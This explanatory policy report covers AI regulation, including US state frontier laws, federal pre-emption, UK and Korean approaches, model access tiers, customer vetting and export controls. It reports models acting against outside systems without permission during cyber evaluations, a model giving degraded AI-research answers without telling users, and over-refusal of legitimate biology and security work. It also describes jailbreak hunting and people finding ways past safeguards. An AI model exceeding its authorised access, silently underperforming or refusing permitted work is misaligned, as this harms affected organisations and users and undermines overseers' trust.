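California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' S.B. 315 instead target catastrophes caused by the most capable models. S.B. 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but would fall outside S.B. 53. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens for the law to apply.

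A large developer in California must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own published plan.

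New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The amended version is due to apply from January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. The amendments removed a much stronger provision in the legislature's original bill, a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois goes further than both states by requiring outside evaluation.

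None of these laws restricts who can get a model. A developer can sell a model to anyone, or publish its weights, as long as it has a plan, follows it and reports what goes wrong. The developer chooses whether the plan includes a promise to keep a dangerous model from the public. If it does, the state can punish the developer for breaking that promise.

This approach is easy for officials to administer because they do not need to judge whether a model is safe. But a state could learn of a serious danger from a company's report and have no clear power under these laws to stop the model's release. There is a separate dispute about whether duties on models are justified at all.

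### The attempt to displace state laws

In American law, federal rules can override state ones, which is called pre-emption. The AI industry and the Trump administration want federal rules to pre-empt much of state AI law. They argue that a company training one model for the whole country cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules, and that small companies would suffer most. Congress has been reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

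President Trump took a different approach on 11 December 2025, signing an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list the most objectionable laws. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a federal statute that would pre-empt state AI laws, with exceptions for some, including those on child safety. Colorado's law was the only one he specifically criticised in the order.

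An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by statute, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. The administration's lawyers have a difficult case on both grounds. Congress has passed no general AI statute for state laws to conflict with. The lawyers can argue that one state is unlawfully regulating business in the others, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork from pigs raised mostly in other states. States could also challenge the threat to withhold money, since Congress normally sets the conditions on federal grants. Even so, states may change their laws without losing in court. Colorado rewrote its law within weeks of the Justice Department joining the case, although local businesses had pressed for changes long before.

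The complaint about fifty sets of rules is stronger for some laws than for others. A company that sells hiring software faces different definitions and duties in Colorado and New York City. The frontier laws are much more alike, because New York copied California, and a developer could probably write one safety plan for all three states. States reply that pre-emption without a federal replacement would leave nothing in force. Congress could settle the dispute by passing one of the bills now before it.

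### Britain and South Korea

Britain has chosen not to write a general AI law. In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them with the powers they already had. The financial regulator deals with a bank's lending model, the medicines regulator with diagnostic software, and the data protection regulator with the personal data used in either.

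These regulators know their industries, and they can act without waiting for a new statute or for technical standards like the EU's. But none of them has clear authority over the developer of a general-purpose model, even if a flaw in the model affects banks, hospitals and schools at once. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but relies on agreements with the companies. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by early 2026.

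South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, regulates both uses and models, as the EU's law does. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage its risks, explain its results and keep a human in charge. Each company first judges whether its own system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. Companies must also tell users when a product relies on generative AI. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

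The Korean law doesn't ban any uses of AI, and many of its articles promote the industry through support for data centres, training data and start-ups. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is very small for a large developer. The government also promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

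## Whether to regulate uses or models

Supporters of Britain's approach, which regulates uses, argue that a model's danger depends on what it is used for, so the rules should apply to the use. Others would regulate how developers build, test and guard a model, regardless of how customers use it. They reply that some harms occur in settings where a regulator of uses has no one to oversee.

### The case for regulating uses

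Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information it needs to recognise misuse. A phishing email, for example, lures someone into opening a harmful link or attachment, but its text may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The model never sees the harmful attachment or web page, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary office emails too.

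Narayanan and Kapoor think that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. Much of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to know is ordinary biology, and a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

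Because harmful requests are rare, even a fairly accurate filter would refuse far more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, and that a filter catches 90% of these while wrongly refusing 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 90 of the 100 phishing requests and refuse 9,999 innocent ones, or about 111 for each phishing request it stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a host to detect misuse better by reviewing an account's whole history, since hundreds of requests reveal more than a single one. But they would rely mostly on defences where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

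General-purpose models also have no common purpose for a regulator to write rules around. Programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers and vet tenants tend to go wrong in similar ways, so one law on discrimination and explanations can cover them all. But a general-purpose model may leak a client's secrets when it drafts a contract and introduce a security flaw when it writes code. Wang and colleagues argue that the features all these uses share are mostly technical, such as the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it. They expect rules based on such features to be broad but shallow.

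A compute threshold can miss a bot that spreads misinformation, which may need little computation to train, and catch a harmless climate model, which may need a great deal. The EU avoids catching such climate models by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues cite EU law on genetically modified crops as an example of companies evading a technical definition. The law targeted recombinant DNA, a way of splicing genes. Seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead, and got crops with similar commercial traits that might be no safer.

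Supporters of regulating uses argue that existing regulators already know their fields. Copyright lawyers have spent decades working out what counts as copying, and biosecurity officials have spent decades keeping dangerous pathogens from people who might misuse them. The two fields tolerate very different amounts of risk, so a single AI law would probably suit neither. Supporters also argue, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, that rules on use let developers experiment without licences and large numbers of technical standards, though Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves would regulate the largest developers as companies.

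The weakness of compute as a measure is a reason to choose a better trigger for model rules, such as a company's spending, but doesn't by itself count against having such rules. The argument that harm depends on context is strong for fraud and propaganda, where a harmful output can look exactly like a harmless one, but weaker for hacking. A model that finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writes a program to exploit it has done much of the work of an attack. The bank's own engineers might have asked for the same thing, so context still matters, but a regulator can recognise the ability as dangerous without knowing who will use it.

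### The case for regulating models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for regulating models. Its contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford to comply with strict rules more easily than smaller rivals. The paper covers highly capable general models that might, for example, let a non-expert make a biological weapon. It leaves out narrow models, such as one trained to find toxic molecules, because the maker can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can deal with it.

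Anderljung and colleagues accept that sector rules are valuable but expect them to miss some of the worst risks. A bank supervisor can inspect banks because they need its permission to operate, but criminals, terrorists and hostile states don't ask for permission. Criminal law already forbids most of what they might do with a model, but that helps only if the police can catch them or the threat of punishment deters them.

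A flaw in a popular model can also affect every product built on it. Suppose that ten hospitals each use a different model, and that each model has a 1% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten hospitals are affected is 1 in 10^20. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 1%. The average number of affected hospitals is 0.1 in both cases, so an inspector who looks at one hospital at a time would see no difference. Real hospitals would adapt the shared model in different ways, and some would notice the flaw, so the true figure would lie between these extremes. In finance, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that advances in AI are deepening the connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

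Often only the developer can find or repair such a flaw, because customers who rent access to a model cannot inspect its training data or change its weights. Testing is difficult even for the developer. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as unscrambling words, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how sudden these jumps were. Users discovered more abilities after release. For example, they found that asking a model to reason step by step could make it much better at solving problems. Testing before release therefore can't prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, though it can reveal some of them.

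The developer may also not want to test its own model thoroughly. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that if a company builds the best hacking tool it can from its model, and the tool works, it will have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that helps hackers. They would rather have outsiders do this testing, so their objection to self-testing fits well with a rule that requires outside evaluation.

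A model can also cause harm before anyone puts it to a regulated use. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that models had acted against other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. The July break-in at Hugging Face also began in a test of OpenAI's models. No hospital, bank or employer had deployed the models for that test, so a sector regulator would have had nobody to hold responsible.

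Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards for frontier developers, duties to register and report, and a regulator that could enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of models. They admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise to put into law. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they accepted that the harmfulness of a model's output may depend almost entirely on context that its developer cannot see. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that most protection belongs outside the model, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers, who can't foresee every use, should look for dangerous abilities before release and keep looking afterwards.

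Later replies have narrowed the disagreement. Cullen O'Keefe (2024), who had been a lead contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where it is used, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. Wang and colleagues, who favor regulating uses, accept rules on the technology as a last resort. They would allow such rules only when rules on use are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs. They cite nuclear power, where nobody would wait for a meltdown before writing detailed rules for reactors, and consider catastrophic misuse of general-purpose AI a similar case.

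### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Medical device law regulates products by their intended use. A flat wooden stick is a medical device if its maker sells it as a tongue depressor, but not if the maker sells it as an ice lolly stick. In the United States, software can also be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intent from the maker's claims and advertising, and from how the maker designs and sells the product. European law also starts from the manufacturer's stated purpose.

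Regulating by intended use works well for software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays, because the maker names the condition and the FDA can ask how often the software finds it. A general chatbot answers questions about both chest pain and tax, and its developer can try to stay outside device law by declaring that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI included such a disclaimer when it launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A disclaimer isn't decisive if the company's advertising contradicts it. But people who describe their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot may be relying on it for a purpose its maker has never claimed.

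Even if the FDA treated the chatbot as a device, it would be hard to decide what tests it should have to pass. A developer can learn a good deal about the chatbot's medical knowledge by testing it on thousands of written cases. The developer will learn less about what happens when a frightened person leaves out a crucial symptom or keeps asking the same question until the answer is reassuring.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about misuse, and they explicitly exclude this example from it. They accept that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed medical advice. The user here has no harmful purpose to hide, and advice to ignore the signs of a stroke is bad in almost any context. The developer of a hosted chatbot can also correct such advice for all users at once.

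Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The states can pursue the claim that OpenAI misled the public without settling whether ChatGPT's intended use makes it a medical device. But lawsuits are slow and usually start after people have been hurt.

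The choice between use rules and model rules matters less here because OpenAI both develops the model and deploys it in its own app. A legislature could pass a use rule requiring any company that runs a public chatbot to direct users with emergency symptoms to a doctor, and OpenAI would have to change its product to comply.

The choice matters more when a start-up builds a symptom checker on a rented model. The symptom checker has a clear intended use, so the FDA can require the start-up to test the finished product. But the model's developer might update the model a month later, and the symptom checker could then give different answers even though the start-up hadn't changed anything. The start-up can't prevent this alone. A fairly modest model rule would solve much of the problem by requiring the developer to document its model and warn customers before changing it. The EU already requires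 the documentation.

### A bank attacked with a model it does not use

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a bank's payment software. The bank has never bought the model, so rules about how banks use AI do not cover the attack.

In April 2026, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, saw major cybersecurity risks in Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 15 May, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement. They judged that the hacking abilities of current frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed, larger scale and lower cost, and they expected the risk to grow as models became more advanced.

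The authorities had no control over the attackers and no clear power over the model's developer, so they told the firms they supervise to prepare. Boards should understand the threat and spend accordingly, including on old systems that vendors no longer support. Firms should fix more flaws, fix them faster, and automate the work where appropriate. They should know what outside software they depend on, including open-source software, and limit how much of their network an intruder could reach. They should also consider using AI in their defences to keep up with the speed of the attacks, and they should be able to recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

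None of this was new law, and the authorities said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the statement as a signal of how the FCA will expect firms to apply the existing rules. A bank that ignored the warning and then suffered a long outage would probably find it harder to argue that it had met those rules.

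Sector rules don't bind attackers, but this is a weaker objection than it seems, because the rules can still require targets to protect themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend roughly this defence. It also has an advantage over any rule on models, because a well-defended bank is safer from every attacker, including one with an open-weight model or a hostile state that has trained its own.

The weakness of this approach is that it takes time. In November the same regulators published "effective practices" on AI. They warned that attackers can now exploit a flaw within hours or days instead of weeks or months, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). The regulators want firms to replace periodic repairs with continuous monitoring, starting with systems exposed to the outside world. They also encourage "hot patching", which repairs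 software automatically without interrupting the service. Firms may use AI to look for weaknesses but have to check the results, since an advanced model can give different answers when assessing the same system twice.

These practices are not binding either. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that "our response shouldn't always be more rules". In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. In October 2026, the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, although that figure doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

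In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, specifically in the automated search for software flaws. That judgment has dated. By November 2026 the Bank of England was citing progress in open-weight models and AI agents as a reason cyber risk had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to use tests of models as an early warning has aged much better.

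The Bank plans to include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of how well financial firms withstand disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). It is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once. These tests can show which banks would take too long to restore payments, but they can't reduce the number of attacks.

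A national regulator also can't supervise most of the companies involved. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors financial risks, told G20 governments in August that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders". Under a 2023 law, the British Treasury can bring critical suppliers, such as a cloud company that serves many banks, under the financial regulators' supervision. But this power applies to services supplied to financial firms, so it wouldn't cover a model that only the attacker uses.

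A rule on models could give defenders time. If developers had to test for hacking ability before release and share the results, banks and their software suppliers could start fixing their systems before criminals had the same tool. How much time they gained would depend on whether limits on access worked and how soon someone else released a similar model.

### Dividing the duties

In both examples, the sector regulator knows which harms matter most. The FDA understands what a missed stroke can do to a patient, and the Bank of England knows which payment systems must keep running. But a sector regulator usually doesn't know what a new model can do until the public does, and it can't make the developer change the model. Those gaps justify requiring developers to test for a few severe dangers, report what they find and fix the problems that only they can fix. But they don't justify asking a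 central authority to certify a model as safe for medicine, law and teaching, because nobody could test it for all the ways people would use it.

The two kinds of rule can support each other in preventing biological attacks. Wang and colleagues describe an attack as a chain of steps in which someone has a harmful idea, turns it into data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, makes a live organism from the data, then grows, tests and spreads it. A chatbot can help a lot with the early steps, but the later ones still require materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore screen orders for biological materials, license researchers who handle dangerous organisms and inspect laboratories, and these controls work whichever model the attacker used.

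Supplier checks against a list of dangerous materials work less well if a model suggests a recipe made from ingredients that nobody controls. The supplier would ship those ingredients without suspecting anything. The people who test the model are best placed to discover the problem, but they can do little about it unless they tell the officials who maintain the list.

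## Where access to a model can be controlled

Someone who wants to misuse a powerful model needs either an account with a company that hosts it or a copy of its weights and the chips to run them. Companies and governments can try to stop that person at several points, from the sale of chips to checks on individual accounts.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it secret, in which the developer lets people use the model without handing it over. The developer has to limit what users can do and stop them from getting around those limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the model. Shevlane therefore favoured cloud services over software that runs on the user's own machine.

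*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides model release into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. A more closed release makes misuse easier to limit but concentrates power in the developer. Companies now offer the same model at several levels of restriction, depending on who the customer is and what they ask for.

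### From the chip to the account

| Point of control | Who holds it | What it stops | What it misses | Whether it can be reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips and cloud computing** | Chip makers, cloud companies and governments that license exports | Training and running models on a large scale | Small models, and chips the buyer already has | A cloud company can end a rental, but a shipped chip is hard to recover |
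| **Security of the weights** | The developer and the data centres it uses | Theft by most outsiders | The best-resourced states, and some insiders | Not once a thief has a copy |
| **The decision to publish weights** | The developer | Use that nobody can monitor | Similar models from other developers | A developer can publish later but cannot take weights back |
| **The hosted service** | The developer and companies that resell access | Use by customers the host refuses | Customers who hide who they are | Yes, quickly |
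| **Particular abilities** | The developer | Dangerous requests from ordinary users | Harmful requests that look innocent | Yes, the developer can tighten or loosen the limits |
| **The individual user** | The developer | Use of the riskiest abilities by strangers | Approved users who turn dishonest | Yes, but the user keeps any answers already received |

Limits on chips hinder a rival developer much more than they hinder a criminal who only wants to run a model, because training takes far more chips than running. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips, but the finished model can fit on one server. Its 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, or 141 per chip. A criminal who rented that server would look like any other small customer to the cloud company.

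Protecting a model's weights is mostly ordinary computer security, done with unusual care. In an early statement, Anthropic recommended two-party control, under which no employee can reach a sensitive system without a colleague's approval. This guards against one bribed or hacked employee, but not against two who work together. Anthropic also suggested that governments require such practices from the AI and cloud companies they buy from, a requirement that could take effect sooner than a new law.

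A developer that publishes its weights gives up the last three controls in the table. A company that hosts its model can use them quickly, as Anthropic did after the June order. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had found ways past the safeguards before the government issued that order.

A developer often has to rely on the companies that resell its model. Anthropic's access programme for security professionals normally requires that people can review automated warnings of misuse. Amazon's Bedrock marketplace does not yet support such reviews, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations it has exempted from its data retention rules.

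### Restricting one ability

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. If a request concerned hacking, biology or chemistry, or seemed to be part of an attempt to train another model on Fable's answers (distillation), a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

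Before the release, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

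The classifiers restricted biologists in particular. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because a request to develop a medicine can look very similar to a request to make a poison. Scientists developed captopril, for example, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, which Anthropic published in August, describes a more precise classifier that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug research.

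Fable 5 also gave worse answers to some requests about AI research, at first without notice. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies, called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon agreed to tell users when the limit applied. The complaint was reasonable, since a researcher who doesn't know about the limit might abandon a good idea after getting a bad answer.

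A company can also restrict a model's outputs instead of its inputs. Since August, some business customers have been able to get their own code scanned by Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot instruct the model themselves. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model towards an attack.

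### Access tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

By May 2025 Anthropic was already exempting a few users from its classifiers after vetting them by hand. Such exceptions became much more important in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements.

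A week later Anthropic offered its next model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, and the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

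OpenAI started its programme for security work in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic opened three tiers to applicants in October and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest tier.

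| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Newest models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Mythos 5.2 |
| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Mythos 5.2 |
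| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking repairs | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Organisations | Advanced security tests and research on flaws | GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

All of Anthropic's access tiers include its most capable model, but they differ in what the safeguards allow. OpenAI is stricter with individuals than Anthropic, which lets approved independent researchers use Mythos 5.2 with reduced safeguards. OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for anyone without Red access.

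OpenAI's tiers differ widely for the riskiest work. In August the company tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue access therefore helps with routine defence, but a team building a working attack needs Red access.

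Approval for security work doesn't give users access to a model's biology capabilities. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company accepts only selected institutions that already have a service agreement with it, and considers their biosafety and security controls.

### Know-your-customer checks

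AI companies borrowed much of this vetting from banks, which have to know their customers to make money laundering harder. A bank asks for a customer's name, address, date of birth and identification number, and asks a business who owns and controls it. It compares the answers with independent evidence, such as a passport or a company register. It also asks what the account is for and what payments to expect, and checks riskier customers more closely. After opening the account, it watches for payments that don't fit the customer, such as millions from abroad sent to a small café. It can refuse or close an account, and the law requires it to report suspicious activity.

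Many companies that make DNA to order add a check on the product by comparing each ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If they find a match, they ask who the customer is, where the laboratory is and what the work is for, and they may refuse the order. They ask first because a vaccine laboratory, for example, might have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus.

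Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* follows a similar sequence. Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must also prove they do it. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

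Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and to pass government ID and know-your-customer checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. An organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract with OpenAI, so a false answer could put the organisation in breach.

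Checking a customer's identity achieves little if a thief can take over the account later. Individual OpenAI users must therefore log in with a physical security key. Anthropic requires organisations in its two higher tiers to use company-controlled devices and run background checks. Customers in every Anthropic tier must replace any API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. An organisation that exceeds its permitted number of users in the higher tiers loses access on Anthropic's developer platform until it is back within the limit.

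Vetting lets a company relax its safeguards for approved users because a smaller share of them are likely to misuse the model. Suppose that 10,000 people want help writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and that 500 of them are criminals. If the checks turn away 95% of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants, 25 criminals and 8,550 honest users remain. The share of criminals falls from 5% to about 0.3%. But those 25 criminals now have a more dangerous tool than the public does, so the company has to keep monitoring the users it approves.

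Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' prompts and answers for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic can restrict or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its rules.

This monitoring is harder than screening DNA orders. A DNA maker knows what it is shipping and can compare it with known dangers, but an AI company that receives a request to test a bank's network cannot tell from the text whether the bank agreed. The company also may not know who is typing. In 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API, but the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) that it did not verify the individual users.

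The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. The checks also reduce honest users' privacy. When Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or driving licence in April 2026, TechRadar reported worries about how the company would store and use the data. Anthropic denied that it would use the data for other purposes.

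### Whole countries and foreign owners

Some customers cannot pass these checks because of where they are or who owns them. Anthropic's terms already barred use in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are under Chinese control. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported region. Chinese companies had been getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use distillation to build competing models.

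OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Its Daybreak programme is unavailable in some other regions.

An ownership rule is harder to enforce than a block on a country's internet addresses, because the host has to find out who owns each customer. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026) described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had used overseas entities and cloud services to reach Claude. Anthropic increased its detection measures in response.

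Anthropic's updated policy took effect on 12 November. As written, it depends on residence and ownership rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen who lives in London and works for a British company should be eligible. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* found that some users reported that Anthropic closed their accounts after they verified themselves with a Chinese passport, while others reported that they could still use Claude.

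For security work, Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might use the model for something other than defence.

### Early access for defenders

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they can repair flaws before attackers get a tool that finds them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers repaired both. By June, Glasswing's first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

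A repair also protects people who have never heard of the model. If Google fixes its browser, a village school that installs the update is safer. But the 10,000 figure counts flaws found, and people still have to write, test and install the repairs. The defenders' lead ends when another developer releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards, which could happen before many of those repairs reach users.

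Cyber defenders outside the programmes can be worse off than before, because safeguards meant for criminals also block them. Many had faced high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and OpenAI introduced its two tiers partly in response.

The main objection is that early access favours large firms. Nolan (2026) described the first recipients of Mythos Preview as Big Tech and cybersecurity firms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which had all invested in Anthropic, were launch partners. A security company in the programme could also win customers from excluded rivals by finding flaws that they miss.

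Starting with these firms made sense because so many people depend on their software. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and later announced $35 million in credits for similar work. Individuals can now apply for its lowest tier. But researchers who work alone, however skilled, cannot get either company's higher tiers through the normal application process, and a rural hospital may have nobody who could use any tier.

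Such a hospital would probably benefit more from a security product that runs the model in the background. Anthropic is working with security companies to build these products, and accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model. These products would protect far more widely, but the hospital would have to buy one from a company that already has access to the model.

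Anthropic and OpenAI also decide for themselves which applicants to trust. Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with members from industry and government might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. If that body also heard appeals, a small firm would no longer depend entirely on the judgement of a company that may be selling to its competitors.

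## Export controls on chips and models

A company that hosts a model can choose its customers, but the US government can overrule that choice through export controls, which forbid companies to supply certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners without permission. Governments designed these controls for weapons and for "dual-use" civilian products that also have a military use, such as precision machine tools. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since 2022. In June 2026 it applied them for the first time to AI models that the public was already using.

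### How an export control works

The US Commerce Department controls dual-use exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and issues export licences.

To sell chips to a data centre abroad, Nvidia first finds the chip's entry on the list, then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not another. It also has to check the buyer and the purpose, since BIS restricts sales to certain named companies and for certain uses, such as military intelligence. If Nvidia needs a licence, it applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application.

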